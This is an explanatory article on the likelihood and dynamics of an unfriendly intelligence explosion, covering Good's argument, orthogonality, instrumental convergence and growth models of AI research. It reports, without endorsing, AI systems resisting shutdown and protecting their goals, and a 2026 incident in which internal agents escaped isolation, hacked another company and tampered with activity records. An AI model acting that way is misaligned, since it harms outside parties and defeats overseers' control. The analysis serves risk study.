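# The likelihood of an unfriendly intelligence explosion and the survival strategies it leaves open

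## What an unfriendly intelligence explosion is and why survival plans depend on it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It is unfriendly if the resulting systems pursue goals that humans did not intend and cannot correct. The idea dates from the late 1950s, and for decades it interested mainly a few mathematicians, philosophers and science fiction writers. By 2026 AI companies were writing about it as a practical problem, because AI systems had taken over most of their programming.

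### Good's argument

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them to take control. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, supplied a mechanism by pointing out that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

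In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined that people would begin with a machine that had only a small lizard's potential for intelligence. They would then spend far more on one with a human baby's potential, or slightly more again on one with the potential of a baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how its own machinery works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning only that science would advance far faster than ever before. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

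In the version people usually quote, from 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that such a machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Most quotations stop there. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, restores the rest of Good's sentence, which requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

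Good opened the 1965 article by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines. He had changed his mind about the outcome, but he still assumed the machines would be built. Barrat found the note among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

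Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later split the argument into premises that can be disputed separately. The premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, though for most purposes it is enough to define it as AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. The argument is therefore compatible with people deciding against an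 explosion.

### The definition in use now

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. The definition does not require infinite intelligence, or even superintelligence, and it does not specify the AI's goals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, co-wrote the paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and others. They regard an explosion as far from certain, according to Olson's (2026) Axios article, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

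Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which amounts to adding researchers. The larger workforce then builds still better systems, and the cycle repeats. Both software and hardware could drive this loop, but the paper focuses on a software-driven explosion, in which algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. It does so because a laboratory can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

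The loop itself is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes its full form as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with complete autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that stage, although its model Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase.

A feedback loop can exist without causing an intelligence explosion. Engineers have long used better computer chips to run better chip-design tools, which help them design better chips, and this loop still relies on human designers.

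### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement about intelligence explosions comes from treating three questions as one: whether the process of AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining, how fast it then proceeds, and what goals the resulting systems have.

An intelligence explosion depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement, which economists describe with growth models. If the difficulty grows faster, progress fades even after AI has taken over all the research. People who follow the field closely disagree about the outcome. The day before Axios reported the warning from Chan and colleagues, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* against the fast takeoff that many AI researchers expect.

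The second question is about what is usually called takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less and gradual if it lasts years or decades, though usage varies. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes AI systems that are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. It calls this "moderate" and reserves "fast" for a takeoff that might take only days. Other writers speak of soft and hard takeoffs. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), many sectors of society adjust together in a soft takeoff as AI improves incrementally, while in a hard takeoff a single project rapidly pulls ahead of everyone else.

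Knowing that an intelligence explosion will happen settles little about which survival strategies could work. AI progress might speed up tenfold for a year and then stall, or AI might go from human level to superintelligence in a weekend. Both count as explosions under the 2026 definition, since they fit several years of progress into a few months or less. A government could respond to the first but would not have time to respond to the second.

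An aligned system has goals that humans intended and would endorse. A misaligned system pursues goals that humans did not intend, whether or not it is hostile to anyone. "Friendly" and "unfriendly" are older words for the same distinction. A system can have goals in this sense without having feelings, because what matters here is how it behaves. Good remarked in 1962 that even homing missiles behave as if they were motivated.

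The people most worried about the outcome have long kept these claims separate. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the control of advanced AI, lists the explosion as one thesis and has separate theses about goals. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is starker, giving human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. That conclusion rests on several premises, including that AI progress does not stop at human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. Someone who rejects one of these premises can therefore expect an explosion but not extinction, and someone who expects no explosion can still fear misaligned systems.

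### Capability and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, intelligence alone would not make a machine wise or decent. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can be used to cure disease or to calculate decimals of pi endlessly. There are small exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection is that a very intelligent being would grasp moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist and move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. The thesis concerns only which designs are possible,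 and these include nice AIs as well as paperclip makers, as the reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* notes. It does not establish how often real training methods go wrong.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals give a system reasons to pursue many of the same means. The machine that calculates pi would produce more digits if it had more computers, and none if someone switched it off or rewrote its goal. It therefore has a reason to gather resources, avoid shutdown and protect its goal from alteration, even if nothing in its design makes it fear death or dislike people. Almost any other goal that concerns the future gives the same reasons. Even a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. Bostrom presents these as tendencies with exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile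 for a system that lacks the technology to do it efficiently or faces rivals of similar power, and a system might even change its own goals to make its promises credible. The reasons to expand are strongest for a system far more capable than everything around it, which a fast explosion could create.

### Four combinations

Setting speed aside for a moment, the other two questions give four possible worlds.

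| | Aligned systems | Misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Explosion** | A patient learns that a cure she had expected to wait decades for is ready, while her parliament faces another irreversible decision every week. | Laboratories and power stations run flat out for a purpose that nobody chose, and the engineers who try to shut the systems down find that they no longer can. |
| **No explosion** | A firm of a hundred people does the work of a thousand, and schools and tax offices have years to adjust. | A company discovers yet again that its AI agents have broken into someone else's computers, and it spends the next month retraining them. |

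The bottom right-hand world already has real examples. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to work through cybersecurity tests in isolation. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. People found out and could respond. Misaligned systems can do great damage without an intelligence explosion, but slower progress gives humans more chances to notice a failure and repair it.

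An aligned explosion is not necessarily safe either, because it matters whose intentions the systems follow. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that a government able to automate its key functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years, which could bring new weapons of mass destruction as well as large gains in the quality of life.

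On the rows, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall at about today's level. It is much less sure about the columns. If AI systems build their own successors, they might find solutions to alignment that humans have not found, or the occasional misalignment of present models might compound over generations until people lose control.

### What each strategy bets on

Nobody knows which of these worlds will come about, so every plan for surviving the worst of them depends partly on guesses about the answers to the three questions.

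Building an aligned system, before or during the explosion, depends on developers being able to give the decisive systems good goals and make those goals last through repeated redesign. MIRI pointed out in 2013 that an explosion might start from a crude system that rewrites itself by methods that do not preserve its goals, so a careful project may have the harder engineering task and still need to finish first.

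Containing powerful AI systems and making society resilient enough to adapt to them both depend mostly on whether defenders can act fast enough. AI does not speed up attack and defense equally. It might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to each patient.

Slowing or halting AI development by agreement will work only if humans can still keep the self-improvement loop from taking off, or cap its pace if it does. In Chalmers' terms, they would be deliberately creating a defeater. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The international competition that made Good a pessimist makes that condition hard to meet.

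Relying on a lead means that one company or state stays far enough ahead to manage the transition on its own terms. This depends on both the leader's speed and its systems' goals, since a lead in building misaligned systems is useless. Deterrence means trying to prevent an explosion by threatening rivals so that they hold back from automating AI research at scale. It fails if a rival's explosion runs its course before anyone outside notices.

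## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Few people doubt that AI systems speed up AI research, but people disagree about whether the speed-up could sustain itself, so that a company with the same human staff and chips would make faster and faster progress. Economists have worked out a condition under which this would happen, but measuring whether it holds has proved much harder.

### The loop and how far it had got by 2026

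The loop starts with research labour. Researchers think of a change to a training method, write the code, run an experiment and keep the change if it helps. With better software, the company can run more AI researchers on the same chips or train more capable ones. Either way, it has more research labour for the next round.

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI running on OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that those computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as the systems of 2026.

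AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from the low single digits in January 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so a second Anthropic figure is more relevant. The share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days, according to Chan and colleagues.

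Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI systems had begun to compete with researchers on judgement as well as coding. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Humans still had to step in on other tasks. For example, GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

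Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour, whether human or artificial. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much more progress a larger workforce makes at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by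 A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β, which rises with more labour and falls as the software improves.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips supply twice as much research labour, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β+1), where c = k^λ

and the percentage growth rate becomes c × A^(λ−β). This rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β. The usual way to express the condition is through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work and the AI workforce is still growing.

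Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements had recently taken to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine gives a total of 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

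With λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, the difference is now −0.3, so the same loop slows down and each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | about two weeks | about two years |
| All nine doublings | about 17 months | about nine years |

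The software ends up 512 times better in both columns. The second company is still improving its software after nine years, but at about 15% of its original speed.

The value of 1.40 for λ is surprisingly high, since economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the workforce makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. With the same r but a λ of 1, the 17 months would become about 23. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly.

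### What the history of research says about r

Sceptics have long argued that research gets harder as it advances. In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that an explosion is far from inevitable. His reasons, as listed in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), include diminishing returns and the possibility that intelligence has a fundamental upper limit. The economic evidence for diminishing returns is strong. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

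This evidence shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1. In those industries, such as wheat breeding, the research workforce grew only when somebody paid for more people. In an automated AI laboratory, successful research would itself increase the workforce. The sceptics therefore need the stronger claim that research gets harder faster than this new supply of labour grows.

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, researchers conventionally estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If the algorithms have improved faster, r is probably above 1.

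In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and output by existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would be enough for an explosion. But the uncertainty is very large, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and intervals that begin at 0.73 and 0.38 for the other two fields. Chan and colleagues took the λ and β in their example from the averages of these central estimates.

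Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are poor. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another. Modern language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature that came largely from computer vision. University research also contributes to companies' models. Since academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, including it would reduce the measured growth of inputs and raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r further.

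The most worrying error would overstate software progress. Chips became far more plentiful over the same years, so some of the apparent improvement in software may be the result of more compute. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in training at great scale but fairly small ones otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme hypothetical case in which the available training compute limits how much algorithms can help, so a laboratory could discover much better algorithms and gain nothing from them until it bought more chips. A software-driven explosion assumes a roughly fixed stock of chips, so estimates from a period of rapid chip growth may overstate how far software could improve under that condition.

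Ho and Whitfill also measured inputs by OpenAI's staff and computing budget after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled. Weighting the two inputs by their share of spending gives an r just under 1. Whether r exceeds 1 therefore depends on whether one counts papers or OpenAI's resources, and neither is a good measure of the research behind language models.

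### Whether compute holds the loop back

All of these estimates leave out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. If a company had millions of AI researchers but no more chips for experiments than before, most of those researchers might have nothing to do.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute. A standard economic formula weights each input by its share of spending, so an increase in labour alone counts for only a third as much as an increase in both. Under this formula, their central estimates of r fall to between about 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold.

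That formula assumes a particular relationship between compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this relationship by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily a laboratory can replace one input with the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. The condition for an explosion is then still that λ exceeds β.

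If σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing without extra chips. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as the software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When staff become more expensive relative to chips, a company has a reason to use more chips per employee, and the size of the increase shows how well chips can replace people. Their baseline model, which counts the raw amount of research compute, gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

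The alternative model treats experiments at the scale of the largest current models as the input. As those models grow, a useful experiment needs more compute, so a laboratory may need ten times as many chips to run the same number of experiments. This model gives an estimated σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

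The two models give opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. In both, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they were buying raw compute, they were buying more of something that had become much cheaper relative to wages, as one would expect if it could replace staff. But the largest AI models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. If the companies were buying frontier experiments, a growing share of their spending went to something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

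The data cannot settle which model is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, following a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. A constant error in this ratio would not change σ, but a shift in the ratio over the decade could, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their alternative estimate could then be badly wrong. Their baseline result also depends on how they calculate compute prices. With a different method, its σ falls to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

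In practice, self-acceleration depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Researchers already make some such predictions successfully, and AI researchers might become better at it, but some methods show their value only at great scale. More efficient software would also let a company run more experiments on the same chips, as long as it did not use the gain to build more powerful models. If it did, its frontier experiments would become more demanding as fast as its software became more efficient, and it could run no more of them than before.

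A compute bottleneck could also allow a great deal of acceleration before it stopped the process. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, where compute and labour are mild complements. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit would rule out an endless explosion, but a year of progress would initially take 12 days. If σ is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, there would be hardly any acceleration.

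### Data and the tasks AI cannot do

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 there will probably not be enough new internet text to keep AI improving even at its present pace. Developers have partly got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. AI research suits this method well because an AI agent can change a piece of code, run it and measure the result, whereas a biologist may have to wait weeks for an experiment to test an idea.

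Ho and Whitfill say they would think an explosion less likely if most past software progress came from better data. Whether that follows depends partly on where the data came from. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering internet text may provide only a one-time gain, while AI systems may be able to help produce data for later stages of training.

The other obstacle is research work that AI cannot do. The derivation above assumed that AI does all the research, but Tadepalli (2026) drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. In simpler models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is absurd because it implies that enough first-year computer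 science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

In his model, the tasks humans still have to do limit the whole project. If AI can perform half of them, unlimited AI labour raises research output by at most about sixfold. If it can perform 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. Greater capability raises the limit, but reaching it takes more AI labour. A company whose AI can do more kinds of work but is no more efficient just spreads the same compute over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, although AI never has to take over every task.

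Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. His capability estimate uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of the length of task that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them, so the amount of AI labour seems more likely to limit the feedback loop than the range of tasks AI can perform.

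The 49% depends on estimates of efficiency progress that differ by a factor of ten between sources, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli's model also includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments or for training. Adding the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would lower the figure, perhaps by a lot.

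Cunningham and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose that two parts of a training run each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute to almost nothing would double the efficiency of the whole run, but progress would then stall until somebody improved the other part. They expect such "growth spurts". They also think an acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. AI could become much better at optimising its own algorithms without improving nearly as fast at other economically valuable work.

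### How close the loop was in 2026

Most of these estimates concern a future in which AI does nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself with the AI systems and human staff of 2026. They multiply three responses together:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
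- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if their product is greater than 1.

They set the first response at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last at 6.5, based on how training compute relates to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. The remaining response must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

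The actual gain was probably smaller than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have required about a tenfold gain.

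The threshold depends heavily on assuming that the return to research is exactly 1. With a return of 1.9, at the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 8%, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough to reach it. But Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, equivalent to only 2% to 4% per point. The loop was therefore probably not self-sustaining over this period, even under fairly generous assumptions about research returns.

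This average covers a year or more in which AI went from doubtful help to doing much of the work, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

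### Loops that include chips and money

Even if software improvements alone are too weak to sustain the loop, help from the rest of the economy might sustain it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which adds a financial loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none could do so alone.

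World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money: growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite. They find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's result for capability.

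Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives separate rough probabilities that three loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software alone, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and about 80% for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because more chips directly relieve the shortage of compute that could stop a software-driven explosion.

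People also have more opportunities to interrupt the slower hardware loops, because these depend on factories, power supplies and planning permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

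## How fast and how far an explosion could go

If the returns to research effort stay above 1, the growth equation for AI research predicts infinitely good software by a definite date. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, the first nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the same model reaches infinity after 19 months, so the infinitely many later doublings take less than two months in total.

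Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model stops describing reality. An actual explosion would end sooner. Survival depends on how fast it goes before it stops and what it has produced by then.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the infinity to the assumption that every improvement speeds up research at once. With AI doing all the research, the growth equation reduces to

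dA/dt = c × A^p

where p stands for 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and reaches infinity in a finite time if p is above 1, with nothing in between. (Ord writes this exponent as r, but it is not the ratio λ/β, although in Chan and colleagues' example both happen to be about 1.39.)

In practice, a company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. In AI research, each step could take months.

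Each round of improvement makes AI only finitely better, so AI could become infinitely good by a certain date only by completing infinitely many rounds before then. The lengths of the rounds would have to add up to a finite total. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. The improvements would also have to add up to an infinite total, though they need not get bigger from round to round.

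If rounds shrink too slowly, even enormous improvements won't take the process to infinity in a finite time. A process that does reach infinity can still be slow. In Ord's example, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first and adds an improvement of 1/n. If the first round takes a year, reaching infinity takes about a century.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of a much faster case in 1985. It assumes that computers double in speed every two years until AI running on them takes over improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. In the model, computing speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

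Now suppose that every round takes at least three months. Chan and colleagues report that leading training runs can take that long or longer.

| Round | Ends, without a floor | Ends, with a three-month floor | Computing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 2 | year 2 | 2× |
| 2 | year 3 | year 3 | 4× |
| 3 | year 3.5 | year 3.5 | 8× |
| 4 | year 3.75 | year 3.75 | 16× |
| 5 | year 3.875 | year 4 | 32× |
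| 6 | year 3.94 | year 4.25 | 64× |
| 10 | about a day and a half before year 4 | year 5.25 | 1,024× |

With the floor, computers are 32 times faster at year 4 instead of infinitely faster. From then on there are four rounds a year, each doubling speed, so speed grows 16-fold a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, but much faster than the initial rate of about 1.4-fold a year.

Growth settles into an exponential here because every round brings the same percentage gain. If the percentage gain increases from round to round, growth stays faster than exponential even with a floor. Li and colleagues show this by adding a fixed delay to Chan and colleagues' model, so that an improvement helps research only some time after its discovery. Any delay removes the infinity, but with a three-month delay, the logarithm of software quality still eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software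 that was 100 times better than at the start would be 10,000 times better about six months later, and 100 million times better about six months after that.

Growth of this kind is a rare borderline case in the continuous equation, but Ord shows that it is the normal result when improvement comes in rounds with a minimum duration.

Ord thinks there is likely a minimum time that each round of self-improvement must take. An AI agent can redesign its own software tools in seconds, but a better method of initial training takes months to try out, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick changes improve only a small part of the system, and their gains would soon run out if the slower parts stayed the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up while the rounds shortened, then continue at a very high but steady rate, and finally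 level off as the technology approached its limits.

Nobody knows the minimum time, which could be less than three months. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its initial training, and that more efficient training reaches a given level of ability sooner. They found no direct evidence on how far either method could go.

### How many researchers can work at once

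The standard growth models also assume that a company can make research go as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right. He imagines engineers trying to make robots more cheaply at a factory. No number of extra engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they have learned.

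AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them. The researchers also have to coordinate, and copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

At any moment there is therefore a limit to how much research effort a company can use productively. Better tools can raise it. An accurate simulator would let the robot factory test many changes at once, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents already lets a project use more of them. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly such tools improve:

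- If they keep up with the growth in AI researchers, the standard result holds and r alone determines whether progress accelerates.
- If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

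An r above 1 would then be necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Trammell does not claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI systems doing research can share code and experimental records without years of training, so replacing humans with them could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. Hardly anyone has tried to measure the limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping.

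Until somebody does this, the faster forecasts depend on a long extrapolation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these growth models against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold for the enormous workforce that full automation would create.

### How much better software could get

An explosion also needs room for improvement. Researchers usually measure this in effective compute, the computing power a developer with older software would need to get the same result. Each tenfold gain is one order of magnitude.

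Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that better software alone could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten-trillion-fold. They start from the human brain, which performs roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They expected training a future model, called GPT-6, to take 10^29 operations. If that model were about as capable as a person, it would be learning 100,000 times less efficiently than a brain, so software could gain five orders of magnitude by matching the brain's efficiency.

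They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is itself far from ideal. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution arrived at the brain's design by blind search under tight biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with 13 in the middle.

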